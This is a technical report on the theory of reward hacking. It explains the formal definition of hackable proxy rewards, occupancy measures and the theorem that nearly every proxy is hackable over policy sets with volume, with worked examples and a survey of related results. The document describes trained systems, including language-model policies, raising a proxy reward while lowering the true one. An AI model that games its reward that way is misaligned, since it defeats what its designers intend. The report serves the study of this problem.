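# Reward hackability theorems and the policies that training can reach

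## Proxy rewards, policies and the definition of hackability

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers can rarely express exactly what they want in numbers, so training usually uses a proxy reward, which is a hand-written formula or a model fitted to human judgements that approximates the true reward. Reward hacking happens when training increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The same problem occurs outside computing. For example, universities have rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart.

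Examples like these accumulated for years before Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of a hackable proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy, and started with the simpler question of when doing so could lead to worse behaviour. They proved that nearly every proxy is hackable if all possible policies are considered. Training a neural network produces only a few of those policies, so people disagree about what the theorem means for real systems.

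### States, actions and policies

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, and the environment then moves it to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward that arrives t steps from now a weight of γ^t.

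Skalse and colleagues use "environment" to mean all of this except the reward, so they can compare a proxy with a true reward in the same environment. They assume finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent (or non-stationary) policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. A neural network that takes in a description of the state and outputs action probabilities is a policy, and so is a language model. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, so each episode lasts one step. The definitions below then apply unchanged to chatbots, although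 the number of possible responses is enormous.

### Return as a weighted sum of visits

The return of a policy, written J(π), is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns. Computing it directly means averaging over every path the system might take. There is a shortcut. For each state s and action a, let F(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. These are the policy's visit counts. Since every visit to the pair (s, a) earns R(s, a), one can group the rewards by where the policy earned them rather than by when:

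J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

The return is the inner product of the reward R and the visit counts F. The designer chooses R, the policy and the environment together determine F, and the two are combined only in this product.

A small environment from elsewhere in Skalse and colleagues' paper illustrates the identity. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1", which always succeed. The system starts in either state with probability one half, and γ is 0.5. The reward is 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 2 for moving from 1 to 0, and 1 for staying in state 1.

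The policy that always goes to 0 starts in state 0 half the time and stays there, which gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 discounted visits to "stay in 0". The other half of the time, it starts in state 1, moves to state 0 (one visit to "move from 1 to 0") and then stays there, which gives 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1 discounted visit to "stay in 0". The average visit counts are 1.5 for "stay in 0" and 0.5 for "move from 1 to 0", so the return is 1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The same calculation gives these results for all four deterministic policies.

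| Policy | Stay in 0 | Move 0 to 1 | Move 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Always stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

The visit counts in every row add up to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ). A policy cannot visit more, only elsewhere.

Much of the literature calls visit counts "occupancy measures", sometimes after rescaling them to add up to one. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says they are appealing because they remove the recursive structure of the expected return. They also turn questions about policies into questions about shapes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the visit counts of all policies fill a flat-sided solid, with a deterministic policy at every corner. In the two-state environment, the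 solid is a flat quadrilateral whose corners are the four rows of the table. A reward function is a direction across this shape, and a policy's return depends on how far along that direction its visit counts lie.

When γ is below 1, every policy with memory has the same discounted visit counts as some stationary policy, which chooses actions using only the current state. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved this in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*. In each state, the stationary policy chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's discounted visits to the state. For example, suppose a policy picks at random on its first step whether to stay or to switch, then uses its memory to repeat that choice forever. Its visit counts are the average of the "always stay put" and "always switch" rows, 0.5 in every column, and its return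 is 3. A stationary policy that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose where to go has the same visit counts and return, although its paths look very different. Policies with the same visit counts have the same return under every reward of the kind considered here, so if two rewards disagree about a pair of history-dependent policies, they also disagree about some pair of stationary ones.

### Definition 1

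The definition of hackability needs an environment and a set of policies Π over which to compare the two rewards. Call the rewards R₁ and R₂, with returns J₁ and J₂. According to Skalse and colleagues, they are hackable relative to Π and that environment if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable on a set of policies Π when they rank at least one pair of policies in Π in opposite ways. Such a pair is called an inversion. If Π contains no inversions, the rewards are unhackable.

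For example, suppose that in the two-state environment the reward in the table is the true reward, and the proxy gives 1 for every step in state 1 and 0 otherwise. "Always go to 1" has a proxy return of 1.5 and a true return of 3, while "always switch" has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 5. Training that moved the policy from "always switch" to "always go to 1" would raise the proxy return by 0.5 and lower the true return by 2.

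Both inequalities are strict, so ties never count as disagreement. Li and colleagues stress the same point about their own variant of the definition, in which two policies that tie for the best proxy return can differ in true return without this counting as hacking. The definition is lenient only about ties, so a proxy can fail to measure something the designer cares about and still be unhackable, as long as it never ranks the worse policy strictly higher.

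In the extreme case, the proxy gives every policy in Π the same return. Such a reward is called trivial on Π. It is unhackable with respect to any other reward, but useless as a proxy. A reward can be trivial even if it differs between transitions. In the two-state environment, for example, suppose the reward is −0.5 for staying in 0, −1.5 for moving from 0 to 1, 1.5 for moving from 1 to 0 and 0.5 for staying in 1. The gains and losses cancel, so every policy has a return of zero, including the four in the table.

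Two rewards are equivalent on Π if they rank all the policies in Π identically, ties included. Equivalent rewards are unhackable, but their values can differ considerably. Adding the trivial reward just described to the original one gives −0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 1.5 in place of 0, 3, 2 and 1. The largest single reward moves to a different action, but every policy's return is unchanged. Requiring a proxy to be equivalent to the true reward therefore constrains the order of policies but leaves a good deal of freedom in the reward values. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes unhackable proxies as those that match the true reward up to scaling, which leaves out this extra freedom and the trivial proxies.

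Unhackability is not transitive. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to any reward, including two that are opposed to each other. So even if a proxy is unhackable with respect to a second proxy, and the second is unhackable with respect to the true reward, the first may still be hackable with respect to the true reward.

The interesting territory lies between equivalence and triviality: proxies that carry some information, lack some, and never mislead. The intuitive candidate is a proxy that is a coarser version of the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues have a definition for that as well. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ on Π if three things hold:

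- whenever J₁(π) < J₁(π′), then J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′);
- whenever J₁(π) = J₁(π′), then J₂(π) = J₂(π′);
- for at least one pair, J₂ gives a tie where J₁ does not.

A simplification may rank policies equally when the original reward ranks them differently, but it may not reverse their order or rank tied policies differently. Unhackability only rules out reversals, so every simplification is unhackable, but some unhackable proxies are not simplifications. Simplification, unlike hackability, is not symmetric, because the simplified reward must be the coarser of the two.

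### The cleaning robot

The paper's main example is a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: attic, bedroom and kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. A reward is a list of three non-negative numbers, one per room in that order, and the return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms the robot cleans. With reward [1, 2, 3], cleaning the attic and the kitchen gives a return of 4.

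The table gives the return of each policy under the five rewards that matter here.

| Rooms cleaned | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
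| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Suppose the owner cares about all rooms equally, so that the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but mentions only the attic and the bedroom, which makes the proxy [1, 1, 0]. The proxy leaves out a third of what the owner wants, but it is still unhackable on these eight policies. If one policy beats another on the true reward, it cleans at least one more room. Ignoring the kitchen reduces that lead by at most one room, so the better policy may tie with the other on the proxy but cannot score lower.

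This proxy looks like a simplification of the true reward, but it isn't one, because it ranks one policy above another when the owner values them equally. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen both have a true return of 1, but the proxy return is 1 for the attic and 0 for the kitchen.

Now suppose the owner mentions only the attic, so the proxy is [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite order, and this inversion makes the proxy hackable. It is the only inversion among the 28 possible pairs of the eight policies.

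Besides leaving out a room, a proxy can simplify by ignoring how much the rooms differ. Let the true reward be [1, 1.5, 2] and the proxy [1, 1, 1], which counts the rooms cleaned. The best single room is worth 2 and the worst pair is worth 2.5, so cleaning more rooms is always better by the true reward too, and the two rewards are unhackable. This proxy does qualify as a simplification, because the true reward has no ties for it to break.

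If the kitchen's value rises from 2 to 3, the proxy becomes hackable. The kitchen alone is then worth 3 and the attic and bedroom together only 2.5, but the unchanged proxy still ranks the pair of rooms higher. The two policies tie when the kitchen is worth 2.5, and the proxy is hackable at any value above that.

Skalse and colleagues conclude, roughly, that a proxy can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail it keeps. They acknowledge that they found no simple rule for applying this. Even in the robot example, one has to check that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

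These verdicts all assume that the robot's policies are deterministic. If the robot can randomize, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is no longer safe. A policy that always cleans the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. A policy that cleans both the bedroom and the kitchen with probability 0.8, and otherwise does nothing, has a proxy return of 0.8 and a true return of 1.6. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over any policy set with volume, every proxy is hackable unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

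### What the definition leaves out

Definition 1 depends only on how the two rewards order policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the definition from rewards to models of how an environment behaves, calls this an ordinal notion of safety, as opposed to a cardinal one that measures how far off the numbers are. A proxy equal to a thousand times the true reward is unhackable, even though its values are far off. If the true reward is [1, 1.01, 1] and the proxy is [1.01, 1, 1], no value is off by more than 0.01, but the pair is hackable because the proxy reverses the order of the attic and the bedroom.

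So the size of an inversion does not affect whether it counts. The same 2026 paper concedes that a yes-or-no notion is restrictive, since small and rare inversions are unlikely to matter much for safety. It proposes a version with a tolerance ε, in which an inversion counts only if the gaps in true return and proxy return are both larger than ε. In the cleaning robot example, the inversion under [1, 0, 0] still counts at any tolerance below 1, and the one created by the valuable kitchen still counts at any tolerance below 0.5. Skalse and colleagues suggest something similar but measure only the gap in true return. Their version seems better for rewards, because multiplying a proxy by ten doesn't change which policies it ranks highest but can change the result of a test that uses the proxy's gap.

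The definition also ignores how many inversions there are and how likely training is to reach one. The proxy [1, 0, 0] reverses the owner's ranking of one pair in 28. A proxy that paid the robot −1 for every room it cleaned would reverse 22, which is every pair the owner is not indifferent about. Both are hackable, and the definition does not distinguish degrees of hackability. This is the central criticism made by Laidlaw and colleagues, who call the definition "clearly too restrictive". They want a better one to separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal, and to count an outcome as hacking only if its true return falls below a set level. They would not necessarily call it hacking if optimising a proxy gave mediocre results that were not obviously bad. Definition 1 has no such level because it compares policies only with one another.

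The definition of hackability also ignores the path of optimisation. A training run produces a sequence of policies, each a modification of the last, and tends to move towards higher proxy return. Yet an inversion between two policies counts even if no run would ever visit them. Skalse and colleagues left the path out on purpose, because they wanted a guarantee that covers every pair of policies and so holds whatever the optimiser does. They concede that this is conservative, and defend it on the ground that optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results are often highly random and suboptimal. Looking only at the optimum is not enough, because training may not find the best policy under the proxy. Progress may not be gradual either. They cite experiments in which proxy and true reward rose together for a while, and then the true reward abruptly collapsed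 as the proxy kept climbing. They also mention a simulated running robot that, after better tuning of the training set-up, learned to cartwheel so well that it broke the simulator.

The oddest feature of Definition 1 is its symmetry. The condition stays the same if the true reward and the proxy are swapped, even though training follows only the proxy. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish an inversion caused by a bad policy that the proxy overvalues from one caused by an excellent policy that the proxy undervalues. Training may well drift towards the bad policy. If it never comes near the excellent one, the designer has missed an opportunity but has lost nothing they had.

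Skalse and colleagues consider this the main problem with how strict their definition is. They worry much less about complicated behaviours with high true return and low proxy return than about behaviours with low true return and high proxy return, because training on the proxy is unlikely to find the former. For example, a robot trained to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. They do worry about simple behaviours with high true return and low proxy return, because training might find one early, while proxy return is still low. The good results would lead people to trust the proxy, and further optimisation would then raise proxy return while lowering true return.

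The paper points out that the symmetry remains even if we consider only sequences of policies along which the proxy return increases, because the two policies in any inversion already form such a sequence when ordered by increasing proxy return. An account of which sequences training is likely to produce would help. The paper leaves this to future work and suggests measuring hackability in proportion to those probabilities.

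Unhackability guarantees that no hacking will occur, but hackability, as their paper puts it, is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They already had evidence for this from an experimental study from the same year, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five. In the other four, training on an imperfect proxy did not lead to hacking, even though the proxy was almost certainly hackable in the formal sense.

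A page later, the same paper is less careful, stating that rewards learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". The first half of this claim roughly follows from the paper's theorem. The second half does not follow from the first under the paper's own definition of hackability, because it also requires knowing that training will reach the policies on which the proxy and the true reward disagree.

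### The choice of policy set

Whether a proxy is hackable then depends on the policy set Π, which Definition 1 leaves open. In the cleaning robot example, the choice of Π was easy to see and could be varied without causing problems. For a trained network, there are several candidates for Π, and the same proxy can be hackable under one and unhackable under another.

Π could be the set of all policies. For language models, Li and colleagues let Π contain every probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. They also narrow the definition considerably by requiring one of the two policies in the inversion to be optimal under the proxy. When Π contains all policies, the theorem applies in full and requires no knowledge of the training method, but nearly every proxy counts as hackable, whether it is good or bad.

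At the other extreme, Π could contain only the policies that a single training run passed through. Hackability on that set roughly means that one of these policies had a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return. This is what people want to know, but they can find out only after the run is over, and only if they can measure the true reward, in which case they hardly needed the proxy.

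The policies that a given network, starting point, proxy and training procedure can produce lie between the two. This set is far smaller than the set of all policies, and if reward only reinforces what a network already does, as some people argue, it may exclude the worst policies. Shrinking the policy set can change whether a proxy counts as hackable, just as enlarging it did in the coin-tossing robot example, and on finite sets informative unhackable proxies nearly always exist. Whether that is reassuring depends on which policies remain, so we need to ask which policy set should count when the policy is a neural network chosen by gradient training.

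## Why nearly every proxy is hackable when all policies count

If every policy counts, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or gives them all the same return. Skalse and colleagues give a short proof of this for history-dependent policies and a longer one for stationary policies. The short proof shows why letting the cleaning robot randomize made a safe proxy hackable.

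### Mixing the best and worst policies

If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable over all history-dependent policies, and neither is trivial, then some policy is best under both. Among the policies with the highest true return, consider one with the highest proxy return. Any policy that beat it on the proxy would have a lower true return, so the two would form an inversion, which unhackability rules out. The same reasoning gives a policy that is worst under both.

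A policy can toss a weighted coin before its first step. With probability λ it plays the best policy throughout, and otherwise it plays the worst policy throughout. Under either reward, its return is λ times the best policy's return plus (1 − λ) times the worst policy's. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum.

For any other policy π, exactly one mixture has the same true return, say at λ = α, and exactly one has the same proxy return, say at λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, which is an inversion. So α must equal β. Every policy is then the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, so both rewards give the same ranking of policies.

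The cleaning robot, with true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0], illustrates the proof. Cleaning all three rooms is best under both rewards, and cleaning nothing is worst. Cleaning only the attic earns 1/3 of the maximum true return but 1/2 of the maximum proxy return. The midpoint of these fractions is 5/12. A robot that cleans the whole house with probability 5/12, and otherwise does nothing, has a true return of 1.25 and a proxy return of about 0.83. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards, so switching from the random policy to the attic raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

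All of this depends on returns being averages. In general, a function can be made coarser without reversing any order, for example by rounding its values down to the nearest whole number. But no reward function produces rounded returns, because the return of a mixture has to change smoothly with λ, and a rounded return stays flat and then jumps.

Rounding the rewards themselves doesn't make a proxy unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent on a line whose true reward is a smooth bell curve, while the proxy is a step function that roughly follows it. As an illustration, suppose the true reward is 1 at point A, 0.3 at B and 0 at C, and the proxy is 1 at A and B and 0 at C. Staying at B earns 0.3 on the true reward and 1 on the proxy. Flipping a fair coin to choose between A and C earns an average of 0.5 on both. The proxy therefore ranks staying at B above the coin flip,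 and the true reward ranks it below, even though the proxy never reverses the order of any two points.

### Why stationary policies need another proof

A stationary policy has no memory, so it can't store the result of the coin toss that the mixed policy depends on. Mixing the action probabilities instead amounts to tossing a new coin at every step, which produces different behaviour. In a hallway, an agent that chooses left or right once and keeps going reaches one end, while an agent that chooses again at every step wanders back and forth.

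The two-state environment with rewards 0, 3, 2 and 1 illustrates the difference. "Always go to 0" has a return of 1 and "always go to 1" has a return of 3. An agent that picks between them once, with probability p of picking the second, has a return of 1 + 2p. An agent that picks again at every step has a return of 1 + 6p − 4p². At p = 1/2 the returns are 2 and 3. The extra return comes from moving between the states, which earns high rewards and which neither of the original policies does more than once. The second agent's return is also 3 at both p = 1/2 and p = 1. The proof needed exactly one mixture to match each return, so it fails for this agent.

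Laroche and colleagues showed that any inversion between history-dependent policies has a stationary counterpart, so the conclusion also holds for the set of all stationary policies.

The shortcut is no use for smaller sets of policies. The mixtures run all the way from the best policy to the worst, and a smaller set may contain hardly any of them. Skalse and colleagues wanted a result that covers such sets too, and it says that:

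in any environment, if a set of stationary policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it.

This is their Theorem 1. The set of all stationary policies contains an open set, for example all the policies close to the one that picks every action with equal probability. The result for all stationary policies follows, and the paper states it as Corollary 1. (Corollary 2 applies the theorem to sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies.)

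### Lemma 1: from policies to visit counts

"Open" describes action probabilities, but return is linear only in visit counts. Lemma 1 connects the two. An open set of policies always has an open set of visit counts, and the match between them is one-to-one and continuous in both directions.

A stationary policy has one probability for each state and action, and the probabilities in each state add up to one. With |S| states and |A| actions, that leaves |S|(|A| − 1) numbers free to vary. Each policy also has |S||A| visit counts, and the visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that lead into it. This gives one equation per state, which again leaves |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers. In the two-state environment, each policy has four visit counts but only two can vary freely, so the visit counts of all policies fill a flat quadrilateral.

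Skalse and colleagues instead count the dimensions by looking at changes to the reward. They assign each state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so no policy's return changes if Φ averages zero over the starting states. In the two-state environment, setting Φ to 1 in state 0 and −1 in state 1 gives the additions −0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which is the trivial reward whose gains and losses cancelled for every policy. Each way of changing the reward without changing any difference in return between policies corresponds to a direction in which visit counts cannot vary.

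Next, two different policies in an open set never have the same visit counts. Every policy in an open set gives every action a positive probability, since otherwise a small change would push a probability below zero. The policy therefore visits every state, and we can recover its action probabilities by dividing the visits to each state-action pair by the total visits to that state. This would fail for a policy that never visits some state, because its behaviour there doesn't affect the visit counts.

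The last step uses a theorem from topology called invariance of domain. If a continuous one-to-one map takes an open set in n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space, its image is open too. The dimensions must match, since a line drawn on a sheet of paper is a one-to-one copy of an interval but covers no area. The map from policies to visit counts is continuous and one-to-one, and its dimensions match, so Lemma 1 follows.

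### The proof of Theorem 1

Suppose a true reward and a proxy are unhackable and non-trivial on a policy set that contains an open set. The proof shows that any two policies with equal value under the true reward also have equal value under the proxy.

Let f and f′ be the visit counts of two policies that tie under the true reward. They may lie outside the open set of visit counts, so Skalse and colleagues make a smaller copy of the pair inside it. They pick a point in the open set and shrink the triangle formed by that point, f and f′ towards the point until the whole triangle fits inside the set. Shrinking preserves the directions of the triangle's sides, so the copies of f and f′ also tie under the true reward.

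The visit counts with the same true return as the copy of f form a flat sheet through it (a line in two dimensions), and those with the same proxy return form another. If the sheets differed, they would cross and divide the surroundings into four wedges. In one wedge, the true return would be higher and the proxy return lower than at the crossing. Because the set is open, each wedge contains the visit counts of real policies from the set, so the set would contain an inversion. If there is no inversion, the two sheets must therefore coincide.

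The copy of f′ lies on the true reward's sheet, so it also lies on the proxy's sheet. The copies therefore tie under the proxy, and because return is linear, the original policies do too. The same argument works with the rewards swapped, so the two rewards have exactly the same ties. Since unhackability also rules out reversals, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The theorem allows two equivalent rewards to be unhackable over all stochastic policies. The paper's abstract leaves out this case, so its claim that two rewards "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant" is slightly wrong.

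### The direction that separates two rewards

One can also write down an inversion explicitly. Let g₁ be the part of the true reward vector that lies along directions in which visit counts can vary, and let g₂ be the corresponding part of the proxy. The rest of each vector doesn't affect how policies compare, because the difference in return between two policies is the inner product of the difference in their visit counts with g₁ for the true reward, or with g₂ for the proxy.

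If g₂ is zero, the proxy is trivial. If g₂ is a positive multiple of g₁, the rewards are equivalent. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* expresses equivalence using the angle θ between the two projected vectors. The rewards order policies the same way exactly when θ is zero.

In every other case where both vectors are non-zero, consider the direction

d = g₁/|g₁| − g₂/|g₂|.

A small step along d changes the true return in proportion to g₁ · d = |g₁|(1 − cos θ), which is positive, and the proxy return in proportion to g₂ · d = −|g₂|(1 − cos θ), which is negative. A small step in the opposite direction therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The argument requires only that small steps stay inside the set, which they do when the set is open.

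The direction d doesn't depend on the starting policy. So if a proxy is hackable over all policies, there is an inversion arbitrarily close to every policy, good or bad, that gives each action nonzero probability.

### A proxy with one wrong number

The following example is original to this report. There is one state, each episode lasts one step, and the actions are a, b and c. The true rewards for these actions are (1, 0.6, 0), and the proxy rewards are (1, 0.5, 0). Both rank a above b above c, and both make "always choose a" the best policy, so a designer who checked only individual actions would find no error in the proxy's ranking.

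When there is only one step, visit counts are action probabilities. We can compare the uniform policy with one that chooses a, b and c with probabilities 0.17, 0.63 and 0.20.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| (0.17, 0.63, 0.20) | 0.485 | 0.548 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.500 | 0.533 |

Moving from the first policy to the uniform one raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The move takes about 0.30 of probability away from b and gives 55% of it to a and 45% to c. Such a move raises the true return only if a gets more than 60% of the probability taken from b, but it raises the proxy return if a gets more than 50%. Any share between 50% and 60% therefore produces an inversion. The same reasoning shows that any proxy of the form (1, x, 0) is hackable unless x is exactly 0.6.

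Economists use the same fact when they ask people which gambles they would accept. The answers show how much better people think one outcome is than another, not just which one they prefer. Likewise, a proxy that agrees with the true reward about all gambles must match the relative sizes of all its gaps between outcomes.

Subtracting each reward's average over the three actions gives the projected vectors g₁ = (0.467, 0.067, −0.533) and g₂ = (0.5, 0, −0.5). The angle θ between them is about 6.6 degrees. A step in a random direction raises one return and lowers the other with probability θ/180, or about 3.7%, so a small random change to the policy would nearly always move both returns the same way.

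The inversions are also small. The true return exceeds the proxy return by 0.1 times the probability of b, so no change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fully maximising the proxy does no harm, because it leads to "always choose a". Gradient training may lose true return on the way to that policy, depending on where it starts.

### The same result from gradients

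*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a different proof of Theorem 1. The argument with flat sheets does not carry over because the paper also has to cover models of the environment, and return is not linear in transition probabilities. The proof instead uses the gradient of the return, which is the direction in policy space in which return rises fastest. The proof needs three lemmas.

Lemma 1 of that paper shows that return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The state values solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on the policy, and Cramer's rule gives each value as a ratio of determinants. If two functions of this kind agree on a small open region, they agree everywhere.

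Lemma 2 is a local result. If moving in some direction from a policy raises one return and lowers the other, then a small step forwards and a small step backwards along that direction give two policies that form an inversion.

Lemma 3 covers the remaining case, in which the two gradients point the same way throughout an open set, wherever neither is zero. Rigidity extends this agreement to all policies that give every action some probability. If two such policies tie under one reward, a path of policies connects them along which the return under that reward stays constant, because the visit counts of the tied policies form a flat slice through a convex solid. The return under the other reward has a gradient in the same direction, so it stays constant too. The two rewards therefore have the same ties, and since their returns increase in the same directions, the rewards are equivalent.

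If the gradients point in different directions at some policy in the open set, there is an inversion by Lemma 2. Otherwise, the rewards are equivalent by Lemma 3. Applied to rewards, this result is Corollary 3 of the paper, which has the same content as Theorem 1.

It shows that the result does not require full linearity in whatever is misspecified, though it is not a fully independent check, because the proof of Lemma 3 uses the match between policies and visit counts from Skalse and colleagues. It also gives a test that uses a single policy. For two non-trivial rewards in the same environment, if the gradients differ in direction at one policy that gives every action nonzero probability, they differ at all such policies, and the rewards are hackable.

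### What "nearly every" means

Theorem 1 has two kinds of exception, trivial proxies and proxies equivalent to the true reward, and both are rare. The space of all rewards has |S||A| dimensions. The trivial rewards form a space of |S| dimensions, and the rewards equivalent to a given one add one more, for scale. With one prompt and a million possible responses, for example, the exceptions fill two dimensions out of a million. Because they fill fewer dimensions than the whole space, the exceptions have measure zero, like a line in a plane, so a proxy drawn from any continuous distribution over rewards is hackable with probability one. This fails only when there is a single state with two actions. Policies can then vary in only one direction, so a non-trivial proxy either matches the true reward or exactly reverses it.

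This result applies to a reward model fitted to noisy human judgements, provided its errors vary continuously, because there is no reason for them to cancel exactly. It is less informative about hand-written rewards, because people don't choose the numbers at random. If the designer of a chess program cares only about winning, a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else is exactly right.

Such cases are probably uncommon outside games. Skalse and colleagues note that designers might hope to reward an AI system for a narrow task and trust it not to act against people's broader values while doing it. If the narrow reward is a proxy for the broader values, the two will be hackable. They suggest that rewards must therefore encode broad values "or risk being hacked", and that alternatives to optimising a reward may be more promising. The theorem supports the claim that there is a risk, but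 gives no estimate of its size.

We also can't infer the size of the harm from the measure-zero result. The angle between the projected vectors gives some idea of how badly a proxy disagrees with the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* notes that two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are very likely to be nearly at right angles. At 90 degrees, half of all directions are inversions, compared with 3.7% for the three-action proxy. The angle is still only a rough guide, because training does not move in random directions.

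### When the losses are large

Showing that optimising a proxy does great harm takes stronger assumptions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes. A person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

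If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

One example is a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, with a utility of 20. If the proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1.

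That loss is limited. For the loss to be unlimited, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require two more conditions. One is compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible to achieve or worse than any given standard. The other is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. They prove that compactness holds if, among other things, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Skalse and colleagues say the result applies only to environments with both decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost. This is a little too narrow, since either can make the ratio shrink. In the recommendation example, marginal utility is constant and only the opportunity cost rises.

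In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Compactness alone doesn't guarantee harm, because the harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Suppose someone values happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can fall below zero, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. That is worse overall for someone who starts with 3 of each, but slightly better for someone who starts with 2 of each. Compactness is also too demanding, because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, and proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

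Neth proposes a different condition, which has two parts. Some attribute that the proxy omits must start above its minimum, and every feasible outcome in which that attribute reaches its minimum must be worse than the starting point. Optimising the proxy for long enough then leaves things worse than doing nothing. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but one can at least check it in a particular case. For a university department that maximises its number of publications, one would check whether any number of papers could make up for all of them being insignificant.

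These results cover fewer proxies than Theorem 1. They do not apply to the three-action proxy, because it leaves nothing out and only has one number wrong. They also assume that the optimiser eventually pushes the proxy to its limit. Theorem 1 needs no assumption about the optimiser, but it does not predict where the optimiser will end up.

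## What changes when fewer policies count

Theorem 1 applies to every policy set with volume, and the restrictions a designer would probably try first all leave some volume. Proxies that are unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward appear only in much thinner sets, such as those with finitely many policies. They nearly always exist there, but the proof starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have.

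### Restrictions that leave volume

A good learning algorithm is unlikely to end on a policy with a low proxy return, so a designer might ignore such policies. Skalse and colleagues call a policy ε-suboptimal if its return is at most ε below the best possible. A designer might also ignore very random policies, because some algorithms take the same action in a given state except for a little exploration. A policy is δ-deterministic if in every state it takes some action with probability at least δ.

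Corollary 2 of their paper shows that neither restriction helps. Theorem 1 still applies for any ε above 0 and any δ below 1.

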